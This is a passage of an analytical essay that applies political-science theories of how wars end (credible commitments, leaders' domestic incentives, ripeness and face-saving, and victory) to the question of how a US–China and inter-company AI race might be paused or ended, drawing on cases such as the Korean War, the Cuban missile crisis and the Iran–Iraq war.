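This reply answers only part of the objection. Guarantors may still have chosen the most promising negotiations, and there were only six cases. Walter's coding also favors her result, because she counted a massive deployment of troops as a guarantee if it brought peace. That makes success almost automatic for the two strong guarantees, both in Lebanon. The other four guarantees also succeeded, and the negotiators' statements support her explanation, but the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems.

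The terms of a settlement can partly substitute for an outside guarantor. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor offered the rebels little more than his word, but the treaty divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. In Lebanon in 1958, the political terms were limited, but 14,000 American troops backed them.

AI rivals that agree to a pause are more like states than like the sides in a civil war, because they keep their chips, staff and models and can start again if the other side cheats. By Walter's reasoning, they may not need a guarantor as long as they would detect cheating in time to respond. A merger like the proposed "OpenSeek" would be closer to a civil war settlement, since each lab would give up its separate means of competing.

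### What could bind a state or a company

According to Walter, a guarantor is credible only if it has its own interest in the peace, has enough force to punish a violation, and visibly signals that it would act. A national government could meet all three conditions for companies on its territory, but no outside power could meet them for the United States and China, because none is strong enough to punish either country. Other ways of securing promises rely less on a stronger third party.

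| Device | How a state could use it | How a company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantor | Hard for the United States and China; easier for smaller states | Ask a government to enforce the deal by law |
| Forfeitable deposit | Keep AI chips in a third country that could seize them | Leave money or shares with an escrow agent |
| Physical limits | Use chips with built-in restrictions | Use the same chips, or rent computing power from a supplier that enforces limits |
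| Staged steps | Slow down a little at a time and check the other side before continuing | Do the same with each new generation of models |
| Automatic penalty | Agree on sanctions that return without a new vote | Sign a contract or accept a licence that fixes the penalty in advance |

Most of these measures would be easier for companies, because courts can enforce contracts and licences. Without such a measure, a company can offer only a public promise, and companies have withdrawn safety pledges before. But an American company and a Chinese one have no government in common, so a deal between them would be hard to enforce for much the same reason as a deal between their countries.

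Walter observes that even the most gradual disarmament plan eventually leaves a side unable to defend itself, and its opponent can simply wait for that moment. The equivalent in AI would be the point at which a side could no longer respond to a rival's breakout. Staged steps could build confidence up to that point, but going beyond it would require some other protection.

### How a leading country could show restraint

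*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage. This is difficult because a penalty that seems severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. America's intentions may also change if new leaders take office or dominance tempts the existing ones.

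Governments often try to prove their sincerity by making a large sacrifice. That fails here because an aggressive United States would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, and would make the sacrifice just as willingly. It makes no difference whether the sacrifice comes now or later if the country must make it regardless of how it behaves.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive government and the penalty is 3, the government will break its promise and still gain 7. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would have less need of other countries' goodwill.

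A deposit could create a larger penalty for breaking a promise. The United States could keep some of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, while the host country stood ready to seize or destroy them. Money deposited for a fixed period would be a weaker restraint, because the United States could wait to get it back and then attack. But a deposit large enough to restrain a country with powerful AI might be politically unacceptable at home, and the United States might be able to take its chips back by force.

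Physical limits would make aggression harder to carry out, rather than less worthwhile. Developers could try to build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them, but they can't yet make systems refuse reliably. Chips that enforce such limits could take several years to develop. Rivals would also need to know that no secret systems existed, which might require intrusive tracking of American computing power. The limits could also block useful research, because general scientific progress can produce new weapons.

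The paper also considers weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large share of the American arsenal. Each side would also have reason to look for ways to fool them. The United States could fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked.

An automatic penalty might cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Once a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States might build new systems outside the arrangement.

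Some measures are available sooner. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Each is weak alone, and some could backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might lead rivals to think such weapons were close and to race harder.

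Partial reassurance may still be enough, though, because rivals would also be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it. In the paper's model, a rival refrains from attacking if the chance of American aggression is no greater than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of being overrun. If being overrun would be ten times as bad as the war, the threshold is 10%. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would then abuse it. The overall risk is 12.5%, so the rival attacks. If measures of restraint lower the chance of abuse to 30%, the overall risk falls to 7.5% and the rival holds back.

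These measures aim to prevent an attack, but they could also slow the race indirectly, because governments that fear American domination may take greater risks with AI to keep up.

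## The view that politics at home decides when a race ends

A deal can be good for a country and still ruin the leader who signs it. On 17 November 1914, about four months into the First World War, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his war cabinet concluded that Germany could not win, but Germany fought on for four more years. Gessen (2022), in *How the War in Ukraine Might End*, reports the political scientist Hein Goemans's explanation that Germany's leaders expected a revolution to overthrow them if they lost. Neither better information about the enemy nor a treaty the enemy was certain to keep would have removed that fear.

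On this view, a contest ends when its leaders are replaced or change their minds, or when the same happens to the people who keep them in power. This would explain endings that the balance of power cannot, such as when two sides stay deadlocked for a year and then, within months of a leader's death or an election, make peace on much the same terms they had refused before.

### Leaders who cannot afford a small defeat

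Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, accepted that wars last until both sides roughly agree on the likely outcome, but added that leaders judge an outcome partly by what will happen to them afterwards. He collected data on every leader of every country at war between 1816 and 1995 and sorted them into democrats, dictators and leaders of mixed regimes, which were repressive enough to make bitter enemies but not repressive enough to ignore public opinion.

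His article *Fighting for Survival* (2000) compared what happened to these leaders after a defeat. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

Suppose that a losing leader values victory at 1, a peaceful retirement at 0, and exile, prison or death at −1. If fighting on brings a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of a disastrous defeat followed by exile, prison or death, it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A democrat who can retire after a small defeat gets 0 by settling, so he makes peace. The leader of a mixed regime, who faces severe punishment even after a small defeat, gets −1 by settling, so he fights on even though he will probably lose.

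Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Such a leader may even demand more as the war gets worse, because only a large gain would satisfy the people who have suffered for it. Goemans found that wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

What happens to leaders after they leave office depends heavily on how they leave. In Goemans's *Which Way Out?* (2008), about 8% of leaders who left through regular procedures later suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who lost office irregularly, for example in a coup.

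The people who run the AI race face nothing so severe. An American president who slowed AI and then lost an election would return to private life, and a chief executive who was forced out would leave rich. A weaker version of the argument may still apply. If investors would abandon a company that finished a close second as readily as one that finished last, its chief executive has little reason to settle for second.

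### Leaders who carry the blame

A leader's punishment may also depend on who started the war. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and were politically connected to a culpable predecessor. Her data, described in *Understanding Leader Behavior*, cover 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders.

She found that people at home tended to punish culpable leaders who lost but spare other leaders who lost. Culpable leaders therefore have more reason to hold out for a good result, and on average they got better results than other leaders. In any given month, their odds of fighting on rather than accepting a draw or defeat were about twice those of other leaders.

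*Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) looked at how long countries fought in wars between 1849 and 2003. After two years, about 25% of wars under leaders culpable for the war were still going, against 15% under other leaders, though this simple comparison does not allow for other differences between the wars. The study also found a way out for culpable leaders, blaming someone else. Wars that ended in defeat ended sooner if the leader replaced the foreign minister. The study did not test whether this spared the leader from punishment. A president who wanted to change course on AI could try the same thing by dismissing an adviser.

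### New coalitions and the end of the Korean War

Stanley's *Paths to Peace* (2009) considers the governing coalition, the small group that decides a country's foreign policy, rather than only the individual leader. Three obstacles can keep this group from making peace. Its members may benefit from the war. They may misjudge how it is going, because of poor reports or their own biases. Or they may want peace while allies or hardliners at home prevent it. These obstacles become harder to remove as a war goes on, and removing them often takes a new coalition.

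Stanley's main case is the Korean War, which began in June 1950. A dispute over prisoners held up a ceasefire for the last 15 months of the war. The communist side wanted all its captured soldiers back, but President Truman had publicly declared that prisoners should be free to refuse to go home. He had not thought through how the communists would react, and domestic politics then kept him from backing down. In Stanley's account, Stalin was benefiting from the war and used China's dependence on Soviet aid to keep China fighting after its leaders had come to favour a compromise.

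Then the leaders changed. Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman in January 1953. Being a Republican gave him more room to compromise with communists, and he said openly that he was ready to escalate. Stalin died in March, more moderate leaders took over in Moscow, and China made a peace offer. In July the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on essentially the same terms that had been available more than a year earlier. Stanley's article *Ending the Korean War* (2009) describes wars like this one as "stuck" until such a change in leadership comes.

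Slantchev, in the review that also questioned Reiter's account of these months, finds each part of this story plausible but doubts the whole. If the war was doing China so much harm, China could have ended it and avoided the destruction that made Soviet aid necessary. He suggests a simpler version, in which Mao had his own domestic reasons to continue until Eisenhower's threat to extend the war to China gave both Beijing and Moscow reason to reconsider. Eisenhower could make that threat partly because of Truman's unpopular military build-up. Stalin's death may have mattered mainly because it persuaded the Americans that the communists' new position was genuine.

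Slantchev also raises the broader problem that many wartime changes of government, unlike Stalin's death, result partly from the war itself. If a failing war brings in leaders who promise to end it, the failure does more to explain the war's end than the change of leaders does. A new leader can also prolong a war, as Churchill did after replacing a discredited government in May 1940.

The statistical evidence is divided. Stanley and Sawyer (2009), in *The Equifinality of War Termination*, found a "very strong link" between coalition shifts and the ends of wars, using one data set for 1862–1990 and another for 1945–2006. But Quiroz Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, allowed for the possibility that the war itself brings leaders down, and found that a change of leader never made peace more likely in countries where leaders depend on many supporters,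 as in democracies. A change of leader did make peace more likely in autocracies, but the effect faded as the war went on. If Korea followed this pattern, Stalin's death mattered more than Eisenhower's election, though an average across many wars can't show what happened in a particular one.

Civil wars offer weaker support for this view. *Civil War Termination* (2013) examined 30 randomly chosen conflicts and found some evidence that their endings coincided with changes of leadership. Gaining or losing foreign support was a common cause of the endings.

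One side's decision to stop may not be enough to end a race. After the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, they refused to go on fighting Germany, declared "neither war nor peace" and left the negotiations. Gessen recounts that the Germans kept advancing until the Bolsheviks accepted harsher terms than Germany had proposed three weeks earlier.

### What presidents and parties could accept

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a head of government bargains with foreign governments and with groups at home at the same time. The deals that the groups at home would approve make up that government's win-set, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that another concession would fail at home, but it also makes an overlap less likely.

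Suppose countries A and B would both gain from any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% of a prize. If A's legislature rejects any deal that gives A less than 65%, and B's ruling party rejects any deal that gives A more than 60%, no deal can pass.

The American win-set on AI, meaning the range of deals that could win approval at home, looked small in September 2026, even though several leading executives had just said that development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Trump's pushback among the obstacles, along with competition and profit, and said the White House did not want to lose the country's edge over China. Trump might accept a deal that preserved the American lead, but China would have little reason to sign it.

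Trump has also publicly committed himself to winning the race, so slowing down could look like an admission of error. By Croco's definition, a successor from his own circle would have the same problem. A Democrat might share some of it, because the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022. But Croco studied leaders who lost wars, and a president who agreed with China to slow AI could present the deal as a success.

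Winning the race would not guarantee a political reward. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections after winning wars, and Goemans attributes this to voters' doubts about their handling of the economy. A president who beat China to superintelligence could also lose an election if voters blamed AI for taking their jobs.

Midterm elections, such as those of November 2026, replace members of Congress but leave the president in office. In Stanley's terms, midterms change the governing coalition only if Congress gains a real say over the pace of AI, and the president can veto its bills. Midterm results are also a poor guide to what voters want done about AI, because people vote on many issues at once.

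China's leaders have different constraints. Goemans found that dictators could end wars when they needed to, because they controlled their audience at home. After losing the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein stayed in power by killing his critics. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election and could probably agree to a slower pace without endangering his position. It is harder to tell whether he wants to, because China's leaders settle such questions in private.

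If Gul is right that Chinese companies focus more on practical uses of AI than on superintelligence, a deal that limited only the most capable new models might hurt few of them. DeepSeek and other companies near the frontier would still have reason to object.

### Who keeps a chief executive in power

Chief executives also depend on other people to stay in their jobs. Political scientists call those with a say in choosing a leader the selectorate. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argue that leaders who need many supporters provide more public goods, which benefit everyone, while those who need only a few reward them privately (summarised in Quiroz Flores et al.).

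The head of an AI company answers to investors, a board and staff, who are far fewer than the people an AI disaster could harm. A lower risk of disaster is a public good, while shares and bonuses are private rewards. The theory therefore predicts that chief executives will take more risk than the public would choose.

Staff can be the most powerful part of this group. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. In July 2026, employees of several companies used their influence to ask for the means to slow down.

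In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Dario Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and others then said that development needed to slow down. This sequence suggests that staff pressure matters, but Slantchev's objection applies here too. The researcher and the executives may have been responding to the same evidence of danger.

Resignations can also make a race worse. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and started a company that presents itself as more careful but gave OpenAI another strong rival. Employees who leave over safety also stop pressing for it from inside the company.

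By Croco's reasoning, founders should find it especially hard to stop, because they are blamed for starting. Yet Amodei, Altman and Musk all founded or co-founded AI companies. Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that the benefits of pacing would far outweigh the drawbacks. This is only weak evidence that founders can accept losing, because the proposals depended largely on rivals slowing down too.

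ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. He controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so investors cannot easily remove him. Like a secure dictator, he could stop racing at little risk to his position if he wanted to. But he is more optimistic about AI than some of his rivals, and Meta trails the leaders, so a slowdown might keep it behind.

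Founders might find it easier to slow down if success were defined differently. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to ABC News that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes. Investors would have to accept that standard too, but they have invested in companies that promise rapid growth.

### Whether investors slow a race or speed it up

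In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to go public, but OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety efforts. The delay may have been restraint, though it may also have been convenient because OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, and Amodei still published the second part of his call for pacing that month. But the listing gave his company much more money to race with, and it added shareholders who will lose money if growth disappoints.

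A public share price can also give executives a reason to gamble. Companies often pay executives partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an executive has options to buy at $100, and the share price has fallen to $90. A cautious plan would keep the price at $90, leaving the options worthless. A reckless plan has a 30% chance of raising the price to $150 and a 70% chance of lowering it to $40.

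- Expected share price under the reckless plan: 0.3 × $150 + 0.7 × $40 = $73
- Expected value of each option under the reckless plan: 0.3 × ($150 − $100) = $15

The reckless plan is worse for shareholders, who would do better with shares worth $90, but it is the only plan that pays the executive. The Kaiser's government had a similar incentive once it was losing, because it would be no safer after a moderate defeat than after a large one.

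A fall in AI shares makes new capital more expensive, which, by Wittman's reasoning, should make rivals more willing to settle. But it may also tempt executives to stake everything on the next model, or to cut safety work first because it brings in little revenue. If money alone set the pace, companies would respond by training fewer or smaller frontier models. Those that had already raised large sums could delay doing so, and the $107 billion that Anthropic raised around its debut would let it keep racing for some time without selling more shares.

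## The view that rivals need a painful deadlock and a way to stop without losing face

Losses push some leaders to settle and others to gamble on a bigger win. The political scientist I. William Zartman tried to work out when losses lead to talks. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argued that timing matters as well as the terms, which negotiators usually concentrate on. Rivals often seize on old proposals once they have run out of other options.

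### When a conflict is ripe

Zartman calls a conflict ripe when both sides see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate and both see a way out. The stalemate is a deadlock that hurts both sides, though not necessarily equally, and that neither expects to escape by escalating. To see a way out, each side must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one, but they don't need to have a particular deal in mind. Ripeness makes serious talks possible but does not guarantee that they will start or succeed.

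In November 1989, El Salvador's FMLN rebels launched the largest offensive of the civil war and fought their way into the capital. They failed to set off a popular uprising, and the country's elites discovered that the army could not protect them. Álvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought serious negotiation became possible then.

The two sides in El Salvador had learned something about their chances, as the information view would predict. Zartman adds that the deadlock must also be painful. His *Ripeness revisited* (2007) describes stalemates so comfortable that they put no pressure on anyone to settle.

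He compares the onset of a hurting stalemate to a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. Some invented payoffs for a racer, A, and its rival, B, show the difference:

| What they do | A's payoff before racing hurts | A's payoff once racing hurts |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B slows | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| A slows, B races | 1 | 1 |

If A expects B to race, A at first does better to race too, because racing each other is worth 2 to A and slowing down alone is worth only 1. Once the value of racing each other falls to 0, A would rather slow down alone. Both would gain from slowing down together, but each would prefer the other to slow down first, so they may keep racing in the hope that the other will give in.

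Rivals can reach a painful deadlock before the worst of the harm occurs. Zartman's example is South Africa, where the white-minority government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they feared a coming catastrophe, rather than because of the casualties so far. This is encouraging for ending an AI race, where the gravest dangers are also in the future. But Zartman treats the case as striking, and finds that major conflicts usually have to become intense before the sides recognise a stalemate.

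### Whether anyone can recognise the moment in advance

Critics call the theory circular because it deems a conflict ripe if talks succeed and unripe if they fail. Zartman replies that ripeness is a matter of perception, which researchers can look for before any talks begin. Leaders may say that they are stuck, that they cannot bear further escalation, or that they could do a deal with the other side. Researchers can compare such statements with casualties and costs. They might then find a ripe conflict that nobody tried to settle, so the theory is not true by definition.

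This answers the charge of circularity, but the theory is still difficult to apply. A leader who admits to being in pain invites worse terms, so public statements are unreliable. Experienced diplomats also disagree about the same moment. James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited Yugoslavia in June 1991 and concluded that its leaders did not yet feel enough danger for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this "a crucial misreading". Zartman concedes that his theory does not indicate when a party will stop trying to break out of a deadlock and start looking for a deal. *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?* (O'Kane, 2006) examined the Northern Ireland peace process and rejected the claim that the theory can predict when a conflict is ready to be resolved.

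The claim about deadlock has some statistical support. *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars* covers 63 pairs of African governments and rebel groups between 1997 and 2010, and finds that rebels asked for talks sooner after a run of drawn battles. However, this evidence concerns battles rather than what leaders believed, and a request for talks may not lead to peace.

Pruitt's *Whither Ripeness Theory?* replaces the single ripe moment with degrees of readiness, which can differ between the sides. According to GSDRC, a service that summarises research on conflict and development, analysts can also apply this idea to factions within each side. Pruitt's version suits an AI race better than Zartman's because two governments and dozens of companies are unlikely to become ready at once.

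Pain can also harden resistance. Zartman observes that people who see their cause as sacred may treat suffering as a reason to fight on. More pressure then makes a deal less likely, and they may need some acknowledgement from their opponent before they can stop.

### How the same terms become easier to accept

A leader who backs down in public gives up what the deal requires and also loses reputation. Opponents at home call this weakness, and the rival may expect further concessions. A way to save face reduces the damage to the leader's reputation without changing the terms of the deal.

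Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which the leaders on both sides have audiences at home. A public threat is more believable than a private one because the leader who makes it would be embarrassed to back down, but it also makes giving way more embarrassing for the leader who receives it. He showed that a private threat can be just as effective even though it is less believable.

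Suppose that a concession costs B 0.3, that making it publicly costs B another 0.3 in reputation, and that war would cost B 0.5. B compares conceding with resisting:

- After a public threat that A is certain to carry out, conceding costs 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and resisting costs 0.5, so B resists.
- After a private threat that A is 80% likely to carry out, conceding costs 0.3 and resisting costs 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B concedes.

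Kurizaki's example is the Alaska boundary dispute. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let Britain know that he was prepared to use force, and in 1903 the British judge on a joint tribunal sided with the Americans.

The tribunal helped too, since it is easier to accept a ruling than a rival's demand. A mediator can also help by proposing terms that neither side wants to propose itself. Rivals can also describe one agreement in different words. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China set out their conflicting positions side by side. If both sides act at the same time, neither has to give way first.

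The economist Thomas Schelling described another way for rivals to stop in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. He called such obvious choices focal points. In bargaining, a river or a round number can serve as one. A leader who retreats to a river looks less likely to retreat again than one who stops at an arbitrary line on a map.

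### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles. The Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable, so giving them up would do little military harm. But NATO had formally approved them, and if President Kennedy had agreed, he would have seemed to be trading away an ally's defences under threat.

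On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported the offer in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. The United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba. It would also withdraw the Jupiters within four or five months, but the president could not mention the withdrawal in public. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was removing his missiles.

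Khrushchev also sent a letter to get the promise about Turkey in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed it back on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, quotes him as fearing "irreparable harm to my political career" if the letter ever came out. Kennedy offered only his word, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw soldiers from Thailand. The letter could have served as a kind of deposit, because Moscow could have punished a broken promise by publishing it, but Kennedy refused to keep it for that reason.

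Kennedy also had a fallback, which his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, disclosed decades later. The UN secretary-general would publicly propose the exchange, so that Kennedy could accept a UN appeal instead of a Soviet demand. According to the National Security Archive, the fallback was not needed because Khrushchev accepted the private offer.

American officials also had to disguise the withdrawal they had promised. They presented it as "modernization", with Polaris submarines replacing the Jupiters, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. They removed the Jupiters in Italy as well, which the deal did not mention, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. Turkey's generals were reluctant, so Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid and sent a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir. The defence secretary put a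 Pentagon lawyer in charge of the operation and refused to tell him the reason for it. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about a month late.

Keeping the exchange secret did harm. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Kennedy told former presidents that he had rejected the exchange. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his UN ambassador, of wanting "a Munich" for favouring it. For more than 25 years the public believed that Khrushchev had simply backed down. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) reports that even a Pentagon study of the crisis reached the wrong conclusions because its writers did not know about the deal.

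The arrangement also let only Kennedy save face. Khrushchev looked like the loser, and Cuba was among the failures his colleagues held against him when they removed him in 1964.

### The end of the Iran–Iraq War

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory and Iraq wanted a ceasefire. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, insisted that Saddam Hussein be removed, and Iranian forces crossed into Iraq. Over the next five years neither side came close to winning, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

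On 20 July 1987 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 598, which called for a ceasefire and withdrawal to the international border. Iraq accepted it. Iran neither accepted nor rejected it, and objected that the resolution did not name Iraq as the aggressor.

In 1988 the war turned against Iran. Iraqi missiles struck Tehran, and Iraqi troops using chemical weapons recaptured the Faw peninsula in April and more territory over the following months. The US Navy, which was protecting shipping in the Gulf, sank an Iranian frigate and several smaller vessels in one day. On 3 July an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Two weeks later Iran accepted Resolution 598. Khomeini told Iranians the decision was worse for him than drinking poison. The ceasefire began on 20 August.

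The resolution's text had not changed in the meantime, but Iran had several ways to save face in accepting it. Iran could say that it was accepting a UN text rather than Iraqi terms. In one paragraph, the Security Council asked the secretary-general to explore an impartial inquiry into who was responsible for the war, which let Iran keep pressing its main grievance. Iran's letter of acceptance cited the airliner, which let the government present its decision as a response to a widening war. Khomeini also took responsibility himself, and few Iranians could accuse the founder of the Islamic Republic of betraying it.

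The case supports Zartman only in part. Five years of painful deadlock did not bring peace, and Iran settled only when it began to lose. Iraq was exhausted and deep in debt, but it was advancing by then, so the stalemate was hardly mutual. News from the battlefield explains the timing at least as well as Zartman's theory does. The face-saving language had been available for a year, so it can't explain why Iran accepted in July 1988, but it probably made acceptance easier once Iran's leaders had decided to stop.

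### Whether the AI race is a hurting stalemate

AI racing is expensive, but several racers still expect to win and can still raise the money to continue. A company always has another model in preparation, which gives it a reason to think it can pull ahead, especially if it expects recursive self-improvement soon. The contest between the United States and China looks more like Zartman's comfortable kind of stalemate, with Chinese companies staying fairly close behind American ones and both industries growing.

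The executives who called for slower progress in September 2026 provided the kind of evidence Zartman would look for, but they warned of danger and did not say they could no longer win.

The race would become riper for a settlement if racers stopped believing that escalation would help them, for example because several generations of ever more expensive models had not changed which companies were ahead. It would also become riper if the leaders on both sides came to expect the same disaster and believed that winning would not spare them.

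Making second place less frightening could have a similar effect. In the table of payoffs, A races against a racing rival because racing is worth 2 and slowing alone is worth only 1. If A were confident of keeping its independence and a share of the benefits, so that slowing alone was worth 2.5, it would slow down even though racing was still worth 2. This is more attractive than waiting for the race to become more painful, since that pain could include a catastrophe.

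Zartman also warns that an agreement motivated only by the pain of a deadlock is likely to collapse as soon as one side thinks it can break the deadlock, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975. A new training method could end an AI pause in the same way, unless the deal also gave each side something it wanted to keep.

### A dialogue with two names

The U.S. and Chinese governments had made it awkward for themselves to back down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media had dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. Yet at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced talks on AI's risks and benefits.

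The White House called these talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in an otherwise nearly identical description. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

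The two names let Trump have his preferred word without requiring Beijing to adopt it. This is a very small example of face-saving. Neither government had agreed to slow down, so neither had much to disguise. The method would also be risky in a treaty with binding limits. Governments can hold talks under different names, but they can't enforce a ban on "superintelligence" if they disagree about what it covers. Trump, for example, uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is far broader than the usual meaning.

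Other ways of saving face could help with a stricter deal. A scientific panel or a third country could propose the limits, so that neither Washington nor Beijing had to accept the other's demand. A round number could give both sides an obvious place to settle. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Each government could announce its own restrictions on the same day and describe them as domestic safety policy. Companies have an easier way out, because a chief executive who slows down to comply with a law has not visibly given in to a competitor.

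### Secrecy and verification

The Cuban settlement combined the secrecy that helps leaders concede with the openness that verification requires. Cuba refused to allow inspectors on its territory, so the Soviet Union named the nine ships that would carry the missiles home and agreed to let the Americans look at them at sea. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* describes American warships pulling alongside while Soviet crews rolled back the canvas covers. One ship, the *Volgoles*, refused on 8 November but complied the next morning. For the removal of the Jupiters, Moscow had only Robert Kennedy's word, but those missiles stood at known sites, and their removal was hard to hide.

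The Kennedys therefore only had to hide that one withdrawal had been traded for the other. Washington and Beijing could try something similar by opening their data centres to inspection while keeping secret what each had demanded in return.

A secret agreement to pause AI would be harder to sustain than the bargain over Turkey. Removing the Jupiter missiles was a single act, and the president who promised it completed it within six months. A pause in AI might have to last for years and survive several changes of government. A new president might not know about a secret promise, and voters could not punish a leader for breaking a promise they had never heard of. Inspectors, data centre staff and chip suppliers would also see enough to guess that a deal existed. Secrecy could help two governments reach the first agreement, but they would probably have to publish its main terms for it to outlast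 the leaders who made it.

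## The view that races end when one side wins, is stopped or drops out

Many wars end without any agreement, secret or public, when one side wins or both stop fighting. If AI races end the same way, the terms of a possible deal matter less than who is ahead, what rivals can do to stop the leader, and which companies give up first.

### How wars have ended

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, records how armed conflicts end. *How and When Armed Conflicts End* (Kreutz 2010) uses its data to classify 54 endings of conflicts between states. The German research institute IDOS (2015) used the same program's data to count 357 endings of civil wars.

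| How the fighting ended | Between states, 1946–2001 | Civil wars, 1946–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 20% | 35% |
| Peace agreement | 17% | 12% |
| Ceasefire | 33% | 13% |
| No clear outcome | 30% | 41% |

About three-quarters of the civil wars and half of the conflicts between states ended with neither a peace agreement nor a ceasefire. Abroad Review's *How do wars end* cites research by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, who found that 90% of wars before the end of the Second World War ended in military victory, compared with 50–60% afterwards. The growth of UN peacekeeping may explain part of the change. AI rivals have no peacekeepers between them, so their race could end as most of the older wars did, with one side winning.

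However, a war with no clear outcome has no winner either. For example, a battle between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2016 killed enough people to count as a war in the Uppsala data. The researchers listed the war as over because they recorded no deaths the next year, although the two countries had settled nothing. Victory on its own accounts for only a minority of endings in both columns of the table. *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a higher figure for wars between states, with 30% ending in victory. According to Freie Universität Berlin, victory was the most common ending until the late 1970s, and most wars since then have subsided.

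An AI race could also subside even if progress continued. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests that developers might find more limited AI tools more profitable than pursuing world-dominating systems.

### Whether stopping early prolongs a conflict

In *Give War a Chance*, the military strategist Edward Luttwak (1999) argued that outsiders were wrong to interrupt wars, because war can bring peace only if it continues until one side wins decisively or both are exhausted. In his view, an imposed ceasefire gives both sides time to recruit and rearm, and protects the weaker side from the consequences of refusing to make concessions. He believed that the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if the Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires.

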